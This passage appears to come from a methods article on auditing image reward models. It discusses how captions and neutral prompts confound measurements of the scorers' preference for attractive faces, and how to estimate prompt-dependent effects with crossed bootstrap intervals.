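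The evidence for HPSv3 is indirect. *Read It Back* reports results for the generator BAGEL before and after training on different rewards, using a benchmark with short and long prompts. Training on HPSv3 raised the short-prompt result from 75.2 to 78.5 and lowered the long-prompt result from 78.6 to 77.1. This drop is too small to be strong evidence that HPSv3 in particular is a poorer guide when prompts are long. Training on UnifiedReward or VIEScore produced the same pattern, and generating larger images with the untrained model lowered its long-prompt result by more, to 76.2.

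### Four captions for the same edited faces

Mannering and colleagues checked whether their finding about attractive faces depended on the prompt. They rescored the edited portraits with four kinds of caption:

1. an empty caption
2. the constant caption "a photo of a face"
3. a template that names the edited attribute, such as "a photo of a man's face" or "a photo of a woman's face"
4. a caption written for each image by the language model Gemma 4

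The correlation between the "attractive" edit and the score persisted for PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS under every kind of caption. Captions from Gemma 4 tended to weaken the correlation, and they eliminated it for ImageReward, where it was already weakest.

So the preference of the other four scorers isn't specific to one generic phrase. The reduction is harder to interpret, because the prompt now varies along with the image. If Gemma 4 described each edited version separately, differences between the captions also affect the scores and can weaken the correlation, even if attractiveness raises the score just as much. Suppose the correlation is 0.68 and the captions add unrelated variance equal to the scores' original variance. The correlation then falls to 0.68 / √2 = 0.48, although the same edit still raises the score by the same amount. Captions may also mention youth or makeup, which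 would make it legitimate for the scores to depend on them.

The template has a similar problem. Scoring each face under the caption that fits it is like comparing B's 7.4 with A's 6.2 in the first example, where most of the gap came from the prompts. It would be cleaner to write one detailed caption per base portrait, leaving out anything the edit might change, and use it for all the edited versions. The prompt part would then be identical within each set, and any remaining change in the effect would come from the interaction.

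### What a neutral prompt hides

A neutral prompt keeps the prompt part constant, which is why many of the audits described earlier use one. But the effect it measures still contains an interaction. For a neutral prompt x₀,

d = b(y′) − b(y) + c(x₀, y′) − c(x₀, y)

The last two terms depend on the prompt. "A photo" is a poor choice for comparing photographs with cartoons, since it describes only the photographs. An empty prompt can also favor one of them, because the encoder still turns it into a vector, and the scorer's training data may have included few or no empty prompts.

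Mannering and colleagues generated an attractive face with Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, then gave a blurred copy to the much newer GPT-Image-2 and asked for an unattractive face. Under the neutral prompt "a photo of a face", the older picture scored higher despite its misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. ImageReward gave it 0.79 against 0.51, PickScore 20.52 against 20.03, and HPSv2.1 0.30 against 0.26. This suggests a general preference for the attractive face, but a neutral prompt can't show how the models score the two pictures when a user asks for an unattractive face and the newer picture is the right answer. HPSv2.1 seems to favor attractive faces even then, since steering a generator with its scores made faces more attractive when the prompt asked for unattractive ones.

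A neutral prompt can also hide opposite effects that appear under more specific prompts. Suppose glasses raise a portrait's score by 0.3 under "a librarian" and lower it by 0.3 under "a lifeguard". The effect under "a person" may be close to zero, but fine-tuning on the first two prompts would teach a generator to put glasses on librarians and remove them from lifeguards.

In text reward models, replacing the real prompt with a generic one made the scores much less informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared each prompt's average score with the average human rating of its answers. The correlation was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 when one fixed instruction replaced them. They note that the fixed instruction may also be unlike the inputs the models were trained on.

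An auditor should therefore repeat the test with a sample of prompts from the scorer's actual use, such as web captions for a data filter or user requests for best-of-n selection. The prompts should fit both versions of the image equally well. For CLIP-type scorers this takes very little compute, because the auditor can encode each prompt and each image once and multiply the vectors. The average effect over all the prompts is T · t̄ · (v′ − v), and the spread of the individual effects shows how much the effect depends on the prompt, which a single neutral prompt can't reveal. For scorers that process text and image together, the auditor has to run every combination, which means 20,000 scores for 200 pairs of images and 50 prompts.

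The confidence interval then has to account for the choice of both prompts and images. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a crossed bootstrap in one of their experiments, resampling prompts and training runs independently. An image audit can resample photographs and prompts in the same way, recomputing the average effect over the combinations drawn each time. With 500 photographs and a single neutral prompt, an auditor can report a narrow interval for that prompt but cannot estimate how much the effect varies across prompts.
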